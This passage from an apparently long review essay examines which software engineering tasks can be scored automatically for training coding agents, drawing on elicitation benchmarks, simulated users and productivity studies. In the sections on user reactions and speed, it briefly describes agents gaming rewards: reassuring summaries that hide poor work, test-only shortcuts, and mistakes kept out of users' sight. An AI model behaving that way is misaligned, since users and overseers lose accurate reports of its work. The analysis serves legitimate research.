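| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% |

The conversation figures are averages of two runs, with a different model playing the user in each. The two best models succeeded about half as often in conversation, and conversations cost two to three and a half times as much where the cost is known.

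Failure to find out what the user wanted explains only part of this drop. By the end, the work of GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 addressed more than 90% of the task's goals on average, according to a model that graded it. GPT 5.5 also classified the causes of 287 failed attempts. Technical bugs and requirements that the agent was told but forgot each made up about a third of the causes, while misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up 14%. Another 12% were false rejects, in which the tests required something that the simulated user never mentioned. For example, the user asked for a function that takes a web address and a list of allowed sites, but the tests also called the function with the address alone.

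Slow disclosure doesn't explain most of the drop either. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a plainer simulated user, which gave the requirements in about half as many exchanges. With that user, GPT 5.5 solved 29.3% of the tasks instead of 25.3%, and Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% instead of 22.7%. Those gains are only three and five tasks, and both models still solved far fewer than they did with the full description. Exact details may get lost when a simulated user rephrases the description.

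### When the right change is no change

Sometimes the agent should find out that no change is needed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and applied the developers' fix before the agent started. Each issue still described a bug that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the program alone. Agents could edit tests, comments and documentation without penalty.

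Five recent models changed the program needlessly in 35% to 65% of the tasks, even though the bug had already been fixed and they could run the program and see the fix in the project's history. Some never tried to reproduce the bug, while others realised it was gone and edited the code anyway. The instructions greatly affected how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
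|---|---|---|
| The issue, with no further instruction | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to resolve the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then resolve it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then resolve it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

The last instruction also made the agents more likely to leave broken code alone. In another 150 tasks, the researchers applied a faulty fix written by a weaker model, so the code still needed work. Given only the issue, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the instruction allowed them to leave it alone, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Much of the instruction's effect was therefore to make the agents more reluctant to edit, whether or not the bug was gone.

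Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the tendency to edit comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change. They didn't test this by training a model. A developer could test it by adding training tasks that only an empty patch passes, along with partly fixed ones that still need a change, so that the model isn't rewarded for always doing nothing.

### Training agents to ask better questions

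The most direct reward for a question is whether the finished work passes its tests, but this means running a coding agent to the end for every set of questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, used a cheaper substitute to train a small model, Qwen3 8B, which writes questions before a separate agent starts coding. The reward is the average of four scores:

r = ¼ (new + specific + answerable + relevant)

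The first three are the share of questions that the vague request doesn't already answer, the share that aren't generic or repetitive, and the share that the full issue can answer. The fourth gives more weight to the kinds of information that best predicted success in an earlier experiment, above all error messages and other signs of what is going wrong.

They tested the result on 250 issues from which a model had removed some of the information.

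| Who asks the questions | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent has the full issue | 41.6% | – |

Missing information lowered the agent's success rate by 19.2 percentage points, and the trained model's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%. The trained model completed only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main advantage was that it placed less burden on the user. Without the reward for answerable questions, the success rate fell to 24.4%, barely higher than when the agent asked nothing.

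Sun and colleagues trained a larger model with the reward from the ward example, mostly on finding which functions in a repository need editing. On vague requests, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 44.1 when it asked no questions and 64.5 when it asked some. The model also learned to ask fewer questions when the request was already precise.

In this experiment, rewarding good questions saved the user effort without improving the work. Averaged over 20 kinds of simulated user, a model rewarded only for the task reached an accuracy of 56.8, and one trained with the full reward, which includes the question score, reached 56.3. With the full reward, the share of sessions that made little demand on the user rose from 42% to 76%. In a smaller study, real people were also more satisfied with agents trained this way.

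Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on Ask-F1. Its questions and pass rate both improved, and the gains carried over between software and database tasks. Agents can therefore learn to notice gaps in a request, at least when someone has created those gaps deliberately.

### Models as interviewers

Most of these coding experiments begin with a repository and a fairly narrow problem. An analyst on the ward starts earlier, with a conversation about a system that doesn't exist yet. *LLMREI* tested GPT-4o as the interviewer in 33 simulated stakeholder interviews, some with a three-sentence instruction and others with detailed guidelines. The model made about as many common interviewing mistakes as human interviewers do, and found up to 73.7% of the requirements.

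A larger test, *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), gave much lower figures. It paired short initial requests for 101 websites with 632 hidden requirements that the interviewer had to discover. The best of seven models, DeepSeek V3.2, found 32% of them. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 turns but found only 13%. The models found at most 1% of the requirements about visual style, because they hardly ever asked how a site should look.

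The simulated user probably accounts for part of the difference. In a sample exchange from *LLMREI*, the interviewee answers a question about staff roles by listing how many people work in each department. Jin and colleagues' simulated user replies in one to three sentences and never volunteers anything. Jin and colleagues didn't test human interviewers on the same websites, so it isn't clear how 32% compares with what a person would find. The agent in *From Chat to Interview* (2026), which works through a structured map of topics drawn from interviewing experience, raised the share of hidden requirements found in the same test by up to 33%.

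Models can also assist a human interviewer. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, recorded 14 interviews by four trained interviewers with industry experience. They showed GPT-4o the conversation up to a follow-up question and had it write its own. Raters judged its questions no worse than the interviewers' for relevance, clarity and the likelihood of an informative answer. When the model and human analysts were both told to avoid a particular mistake, the model's questions scored higher. But nobody put the model's questions to the interviewees, so the ratings don't show whether those questions would have brought out more requirements.

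Singhal, Carvalho and Breaux (2026), in *AI-assisted Script Management for Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, studied live conversations in 43 interviewer-stakeholder pairs. In 21 pairs, the interviewer had no training but had a script written by a model, a display of the topics covered so far, and suggested follow-up questions. In the other 22, the interviewer had an hour of training and no AI help.

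| | AI help, no training | Training, no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered | 9.6 | 14.5 |
| Follow-up questions per topic | 3.43 | 1.15 |
| Share of goals at the most detailed level | 65.3% | 59.8% |

The interviewers with AI help went deeper into fewer subjects. That may suit a project whose main subjects are already known, but on the ward it could mean a thorough discussion of the allergy screen and no mention of night shifts. Because the groups differed in both training and AI help, the study can't separate their effects.

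### The brief already holds the answer

In the experiments with simulated users, the hidden requirements came from a GitHub issue, a benchmark's task description or a list written by annotators, so somebody had already put them into words. The agent therefore learns to recover requirements that somebody has withheld. This is useful, but it is not evidence that the agent can help people express something they have never put into words.

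The rules for answering questions make this limit worse. Jin and colleagues' simulated user replies that it doesn't care about anything outside its list. For such questions, the simulated user in *SWE-INTERACT* tells the agent to use its own judgement, Trinh and colleagues' model labels the question irrelevant, and Sun and colleagues subtract 0.1 from the reward. Vijayvargiya and colleagues reward only questions that the full issue can answer. Their results show why this works in training. The hidden tests cover only what is in the issue, so anything else is a distraction.

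In a real interview, a question can lead someone to think of a new requirement. The swimmer in Ferrari's interviews thought of detecting turns only when the analyst asked about laps. A simulated swimmer whose brief didn't mention turns would have said that it didn't care, and the analyst would have lost points for asking a useful question.

Jin and colleagues compared their simulated user with real ones over 555 turns from 33 recorded interviews. The two agreed well on when to disclose a requirement (a kappa of 0.73). That supports using the simulated user to test whether an agent can find listed requirements, but the comparison doesn't measure whether the simulated user would think of new ones as a person might.

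If a developer let the simulated user improvise, the user's answers would come from what a model had learned about hospitals in general, and the agent would learn to meet those generic requirements. The hidden tests also wouldn't cover the improvised answers unless somebody wrote more tests during the conversation.

Having a simulated user change its mind doesn't produce emergent requirements. Brehme and colleagues include a "mind changer" among their simulated users, and in one trial it switched to a different way of implementing a fix halfway through. But it changes its mind because its role requires it, and another model checks that every message still leads towards the original task. The simulated user can also see the reference solution. The pilot covered only 11 tasks, too few to show whether a change of mind makes a task harder.

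Models may be able to suggest requirements that nobody has stated. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) gave a model 12 interviews about cybersecurity work at a company and information about the company's tools, and had it infer what else the staff might need. The evaluation is preliminary, and someone at the company still has to judge which suggestions are right, so the approach is hard to automate as a reward.

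Habits learned from simulated users may also transfer to real ones. An agent that has learned to ask when a change counts as recent might ask a nurse on a real ward the same question and prompt the nurse to think about it. Sun and colleagues' study with real people gives this some support, but it measured satisfaction rather than new requirements. Researchers could test this better by having agents interview people such as DNV's ship surveyors. They could then watch those people at work, note what they need, and count how many of those needs the agents had found.

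### Learning from real users' reactions

Real users know things that no brief contains, and they respond to the program in front of them. A company could record these responses and use them as a reward.

| Reaction | What it measures | How it could mislead on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Whether the work looked right when somebody reviewed it | A summary copied at midnight looks right in a demonstration at nine in the morning |
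| Edits | Where the result differed from what the user wanted | A nurse who can't program makes no edits, however bad the code is |
| Continued use | Whether the program suits the work over time | Nurses have to use the hospital's system even if they dislike it |

Acceptance arrives quickly and can reflect qualities that tests don't measure. For example, METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed their tests. But a busy user may approve work without reading it, and rewarding approval also favours an agent that writes a reassuring summary of poor work.

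Edits are more informative, since they show exactly what somebody changed, but many users make none. In the most common kind of session in SWE-chat, the agent writes more than 99% of the code. An edit may also reflect a wish that arose after delivery, in which case the agent loses reward for failing to foresee it.

Continued use comes closest to measuring what people want, because it can reflect needs they never put into words. But it takes months to observe and gives only one result for thousands of separate decisions. More use also isn't always better, since a nurse who understands the summary at a glance will open it less often than one who has to check it three times.

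Written corrections may be more useful than any of these. When a nurse writes that the summary should also show doses given late, she states a requirement that nobody had to know before she saw the program. A tester can turn her message into a new test, or add it to the brief for later training. Rewarding the agent for receiving fewer corrections would be risky, because it would favour mistakes that users don't notice.

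Corrections also come only from the people who use the program. A nurse won't complain that records open too easily, so the privacy officer and the patients need another way to ask for corrections.

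## An estimate of how much engineering work can be scored automatically

How much engineering work a program can score depends on the kind of work. An agent porting hospital software to another language rarely needs to ask nurses anything, but one planning a new system for their ward should consult them constantly.

### Five questions to ask about a task

An engineer can judge how far a program could score a task by asking five questions before anybody writes a test.

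| Question | What happens if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is there a fit criterion? | A program has nothing to measure, so a person or a model has to judge the work |
| Is there an oracle? | Only weak checks remain, such as "the program doesn't crash", and they pass bad work |
| Would the stakeholders have nothing to add on seeing the result? | The tests pass work that people then reject |
| Do the stakeholders agree? | The tests follow one party, and the others see false accepts and false rejects |
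| Will the answer hold until people use the work? | The tests pass work that suits the old requirement and fail work that suits the new one |

The nurses' request for a mark beside every changed dose has a fit criterion once somebody decides that "changed" means changed since the nurse's own last shift. A tester can invent records with known changes, so there is an oracle, and the rule should hold for years. But the nurses may well want something more when they see the marks, and the privacy officer wants a log that the nurses don't care about. A program can score whether the marks are right, but a pass doesn't show that the hospital will accept the feature.

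A task is scorable here if a careful team could write automatic checks whose results stakeholders would overturn at most one time in ten. That limit is a judgment call, but random errors at that rate slow training without misdirecting it, though systematic errors can do harm even when they are rare.

### Seven kinds of work

The ranges in the table are judgements informed by evidence, not measurements. For most kinds of work, the top of the range is the estimate if the software only has to behave as people want, and the bottom is the estimate if maintainers would also have to be happy to keep the code.

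| Work | Verdict | Weakest answer | Scorable tasks | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porting a program | Mostly scorable | Oracle, where the old tests are thin | 60–90% | Mainly false accepts |
| Fixing a reproducible bug | Mostly scorable | Something to add, usually about code quality | 40–85% | Both |
| Speeding up code | Mostly scorable | Oracle, if the test load is unrealistic | 40–80% | False accepts |
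| Adding a feature | Partly scorable | Something to add | 15–60% | Both |
| Refactoring | Only the absence of damage | Fit criterion | 5–30% | False accepts |
| Designing an architecture | Hardly scorable | Oracle, since the evidence comes much later | 0–10% | Both |
| Deciding what to build | Almost never scorable | All five | 0–5% | Both |

In a port, the old program defines most of what the new one should do. Masud and colleagues recommend running the code as the main source of reward for translation, since tests can often compare the behaviour of the two versions. The port of Bun passed its whole test suite but still introduced 19 known regressions, so the range stops at 90%.

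A bug that somebody can reproduce comes with a test, because the program fails before the fix and works after it. An agent's success also depends on the details in the report. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed information from issue reports, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 shortened reports. The top of the range for bugs is based on OpenAI's audit, which implies that at least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. The bottom is based on METR's study, in which maintainers would have merged only about 40% of the AI patches that passed the tests.

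Speed can be measured, and existing tests can show whether the program still gives the right answers. The danger is a shortcut that works only under test conditions. For example, the server that answers from last night's copy easily meets the half-second rule, but its data may be out of date.

Whether a new feature is right depends more on what people say when they see it, and there is no old behaviour to compare it with. Reviewers found that 27% to 34% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which come from feature changes, were broken, even though those tasks had already gone through some selection.

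Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, so that later changes become easier. Regression tests can't show whether it succeeded, because a patch that changes nothing also passes them. The 30% estimate includes refactoring with a countable aim, such as removing every call to an outdated function. For other refactoring, the evidence is whether the next programmer finds the code easier to change.

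An architect can check one aspect of a design automatically by simulating a heavy load. But the design also determines which future changes will be easy, and different stakeholders care about different changes. Grading against a reference design would reject good alternatives. Deciding what to build is even harder to score because that work produces the criterion itself, so a hospital can build the wrong product well and still pass every test.

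### Why the published shares can't be multiplied

A reader might hope to replace these judgements by multiplying four percentages, which gives 16%. CiRA generated 71.8% of the tests that people had written by hand, and 51.5% of the quality requirements in Eckhardt's sample described visible behaviour. In NaPiRE, 52% of companies did not pick hidden requirements as a leading problem. At most 83.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are sound, if OpenAI's audit is right.

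A number that combines these shares has no meaning, because they count different things: test cases, quality requirements, companies and benchmark tasks. The share of companies also doesn't measure how many requirements were hidden, since a company that didn't pick hidden requirements as a problem may still have had many, and one that did may have had only a few that caused problems.

Shares of the same thing would not be enough either. The rule for two conditions A and B is

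P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

so the second share has to come from the cases that met the first condition. Suppose 60 of 100 requirements have a fit criterion and 60 have an oracle. If the two are unrelated, about 36 have both. But the number could be anywhere from 20 to 60, depending on how far the groups overlap. In practice they probably overlap a lot, since a requirement with a clear number is often easy to check. To get a real estimate, somebody would have to take one sample of tasks and put all five questions to the stakeholders of each.

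### Weighting by engineers' time

Records of how engineers spend their time use different categories from the seven kinds of work, so applying the ranges to them requires further assumptions. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024 about 16 activities. They were about 8% of the developers invited, and they answered during a company-wide push on security. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) reports a different split of time for 21 developers.

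| Activity | Assumed scorable | Microsoft | 21 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 20–60% | 11% | 29% |
| Debugging | 40–85% | 9% | 14% |
| Running tests | 40–85% | – | 10% |
| Architecture | 0–10% | 6% | – |
| Code review | 15–45% | 5% | – |
| Meetings | 0–5% | 12% | 17% |
| Everything else | 10–40% | 57% | 29% |
| **Scorable share of the week** | | **12–41%** | **18–51%** |

The range for coding assumes that 60% of coding time goes to features, 20% to refactoring, and 10% each to porting code and making it faster. The range for code review is based roughly on Zhang and colleagues' attempt to turn review comments into tests. The range for "everything else" is a guess. That category includes setting up development environments and mentoring, and a script can often check the first but not the second.

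The midpoints are about a quarter and about a third of the week, but the estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. If nothing under "everything else" is scorable, the ranges fall to 7–18% and 15–39%. If the 21 developers spent all their coding time on ports, their range would rise to 30–59%.

The Microsoft remainder of 57% is probably too large, because it would give the other eleven activities slightly more time each, on average, than code review, which Kumar and colleagues list among the five largest. Their figures may be medians, which needn't add up to 100%.

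Estimates of coding time depend as much on what counts as coding as on who is sampled. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) collects several estimates that put active coding at 11% to 16% of the week, including the 16% in Atlassian's *developer experience report 2025* (2025). It also cites a study in which coding took more than 60% of the time when debugging and refactoring were included. If coding made up 40 of those 60 percentage points and debugging the other 20, those two activities alone would make 16% to 41% of the week scorable. Estimates of review time agree more closely. The median among 100 respondents in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) was about three hours a week, or 7.5% of a 40-hour week.

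The split is also changing. Anthropic reports that the share of its coding agent's sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months, while more sessions went to running software, analysing data and writing documents. Hours don't measure importance either, since a one-hour meeting that picks the wrong product can waste a year of coding that could be scored automatically.

### What training has covered

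Wang, You and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering*, reviewed 115 studies published between January 2015 and May 2025.

| Activity | Studies |
|---|---|
| Quality assurance, mostly testing | 83 |
| Development | 13 |
| Maintenance | 12 |
| Design | 7 |
| Management | 1 |
| Requirements | 0 |

The counts add up to 116 because a study can belong to more than one activity. The choice of sources partly explains the zero. Wang and colleagues searched 22 software engineering conferences and journals, several of which specialise in testing. They left out the main conference and journal for requirements engineering, as well as the machine learning conferences that publish much of the work on training language models. Many of the testing studies also used reinforcement learning as a search method, for instance to explore an Android app until it crashed,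 rather than to train a general model to do an engineer's job.

The survey by Masud and colleagues covered only tasks centred on code, so it can't confirm the gap, but it does show how the available oracle shapes the reward. Researchers who train models to write, translate or repair programs can run the resulting code to score it. For code summaries, they mostly reward similarity to a reference text, and for finding security flaws, they rely on human-added labels.

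Work from 2026 has begun to fill the gap, but only for tasks where somebody already has the answer. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains models to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications that a computer can run. Before reinforcement learning, the larger of its two models solved only 18.7% of the benchmark's problems in one attempt, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given little signal. The reward instead depends on the stage at which an output fails. Code that doesn't compile and specifications that would be true of any program both get 0.1, a specification that fails only the last check of overall quality gets 0.4, and one that passes every check gets 1. These checks catch empty specifications, but they can't show that the description was what somebody wanted.

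*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is about generating diagrams of how a business works, which analysts often draw before they write requirements. It describes training two small models in 48 configurations, with rewards for correct syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. Faithfulness, which an analyst would care about most, was hard to improve with automatic rewards.

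Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a model to ask questions about incomplete issues, and Trinh and colleagues did the same for software and database tasks. This is the closest work to elicitation, but in both cases the simulated users had a complete brief. For future work, Jin and colleagues suggest applying reinforcement learning to full requirements interviews, with rewards for covering the hidden requirements, asking questions efficiently and choosing good strategies. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maintainers' choices between proposals, which is close to management.

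*Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates how difficult each requirement is and uses the estimates to order the coding tasks. The model learns to write code from requirements that somebody else supplied, not to write the requirements itself.

### More code, but not as many releases

If much of engineering is hard to score, faster coding should raise the output of code more than the output of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub by comparing each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

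| Tools adopted | Commits (recorded sets of changes) | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +36% | +10% |
| Autocomplete and agents that work alongside the developer | about +140% | about +30% |
| Both, and agents that work alone | about +180% | No separate estimate |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that agents working alone can't release software directly, so the researchers didn't estimate their effect on releases. The fairer comparison is therefore between 140% and 30%, which is still a large gap.

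Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it. Even unlimited code would then raise final output by only a finite amount.

That is consistent with the estimate of scorable work but doesn't test it. Reviewing and launching take people's time whether or not a program could score the result. A team that releases once a month may put three times as many improvements into each release, which would leave the number of releases unchanged. Some of the extra commits may also be small or unnecessary.

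App store data come closer to measuring what people want. New apps became more common in most of the four stores that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any store. A growing share of the new apps never reached even a modest audience. Developers may be building things nobody wants, a problem no test suite would detect, or users may need time to find new apps. The data can't separate the two explanations. The study also leaves out most software that companies build for their own staff, including systems like the ward's.

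### More pull requests, but no more reverts

Evidence from inside a company looks more favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their merged pull requests. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The paper's cautious estimate of the increase due to AI use itself is smaller, a factor of 1.46.

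The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. A revert rejects work that had already been accepted, so if people had started accepting much more seriously flawed work, that share should have risen.

It is weaker evidence that people got what they wanted. Developers often repair a fault with another change instead of undoing the first one, and bug-fix pull requests grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones in AI-written code. They found no sign that developers opened unusually many fixes soon after merging AI-written work, but code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for a year.

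The share of pull requests with any human review also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automatic review rose from about 19% to 84%. With less human review, some faults may go unnoticed and so never lead to a revert.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect was not statistically significant. Older code may have more unwritten requirements, which would fit the problem of tacit knowledge. But it also uses older technology, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

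### Does training follow verification?

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, made the best-known argument for expecting AI to improve fastest where checking is easy. His law states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees what good solutions are.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
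- A program can check many solutions at once.
- The check follows real quality closely.
- The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. Porting code and fixing reproducible bugs come fairly close to having them, and coding agents have done well at both.

His evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that most benchmarks are easy to verify. But he notes that a benchmark needs to be easy to verify to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI can learn verifiable tasks, but provides much less evidence about whether it can learn tasks that are hard to verify.

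The property of agreement also assumes a lot, since people on the ward agree about what counts as good only after interviews, prototypes and negotiation. Wei does say that work done in advance, such as writing tests, can make a task easier to verify, and requirements engineering is work of that sort. But he gives Instagram as an example of software that any layperson can quickly verify. A layperson can see whether a photo uploads, but not whether the site leaks private messages or whether the next programmer will understand the code.

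### Do skills carry over to unscored work?

The share of engineering work that can be scored automatically would matter less if training on that work also made models better at the rest. A model that learns to find the root cause of a bug may also become better at judging a design, as programmers do.

The most encouraging evidence is indirect. METR's maintainers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on earlier models mainly in code quality, which the tests didn't measure. In SWE-Gate, GPT-5.5's working repairs satisfied more than half of the unstated constraints. But AI companies also train on human preferences, rubrics and large amounts of text, so outsiders can't tell which part of the training produced these skills.

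Controlled experiments provide better evidence about the cause, but they test transfer between more similar kinds of work. Trinh and colleagues found that better questioning learned in training carried over between software and database tasks, though both had hidden facts that a program could score. Huang and colleagues found that rewarding good working habits improved test results, which is transfer in the opposite direction.

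Some evidence also points against broad transfer. GPT-5.2 is a capable coding model, but it missed most of the hidden requirements in Jin and colleagues' simulated interviews. In the study of clinical consultations, answers became less appropriate as training raised their coverage. A skill can improve through transfer at first, then decline once neglecting it raises the score, as in the example of function and maintainability.

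A better experiment would train one of two identical copies of a model on hidden tests, then have architects and stakeholders rate both copies' designs and interviews without knowing which copy was trained. Until somebody does this, the low range for architecture only indicates what automatic checks can cover, not what models can learn.

### The specification paradox

*The Specification Paradox* (Sirqueira and Faciroli, 2026) argues that as AI gets better at generating software, people depend more on correct and complete specifications written by humans. It warns of "specification overfitting", in which a program closely follows the written specification but doesn't solve the problem behind it.

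Suppose 30% of a team's 100 hours goes to scorable work, and AI makes that work five times faster without helping with the rest. The total falls to 76 hours, and the unscorable share rises from 70% to 92%. If the scorable work took no time, the team's output per hour would rise by only 43%. These figures exaggerate the effect because AI also helps with unscorable work, but the unscorable share still grows whenever scorable work speeds up more.

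The evidence Sirqueira and Faciroli cite is too weak to establish that more capable models depend more on specifications. In a study of legal compliance, giving models a paragraph of context instead of a single sentence raised GPT-4's accuracy from about 41% to 81%, and GPT-3.5's from 30% to 63%. The gain was only slightly larger for the better model, and a model might have found the missing paragraph by itself. They also write that language models don't negotiate requirements or resolve conflicting intentions by themselves, but some agents trained in 2025 and 2026 have at least learned to ask about what is missing.

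In *The Middle Loop*, Vella (2026) found that engineers with AI tools reported spending less time on almost all of the six tasks studied, including writing code and design. This doesn't yet match the idea that effort moves to specification. Specification could still matter more without taking more hours, since a wrong sentence in it now turns into a finished program much sooner.

In Anthropic's data, sessions with its coding agent succeeded more often when the user knew more about the subject, but experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. Anthropic counted a session as a success if there was evidence, such as passing tests, that the user had achieved what they set out to do. An expert's main advantage may be in choosing the right goal, which this measure can't detect.
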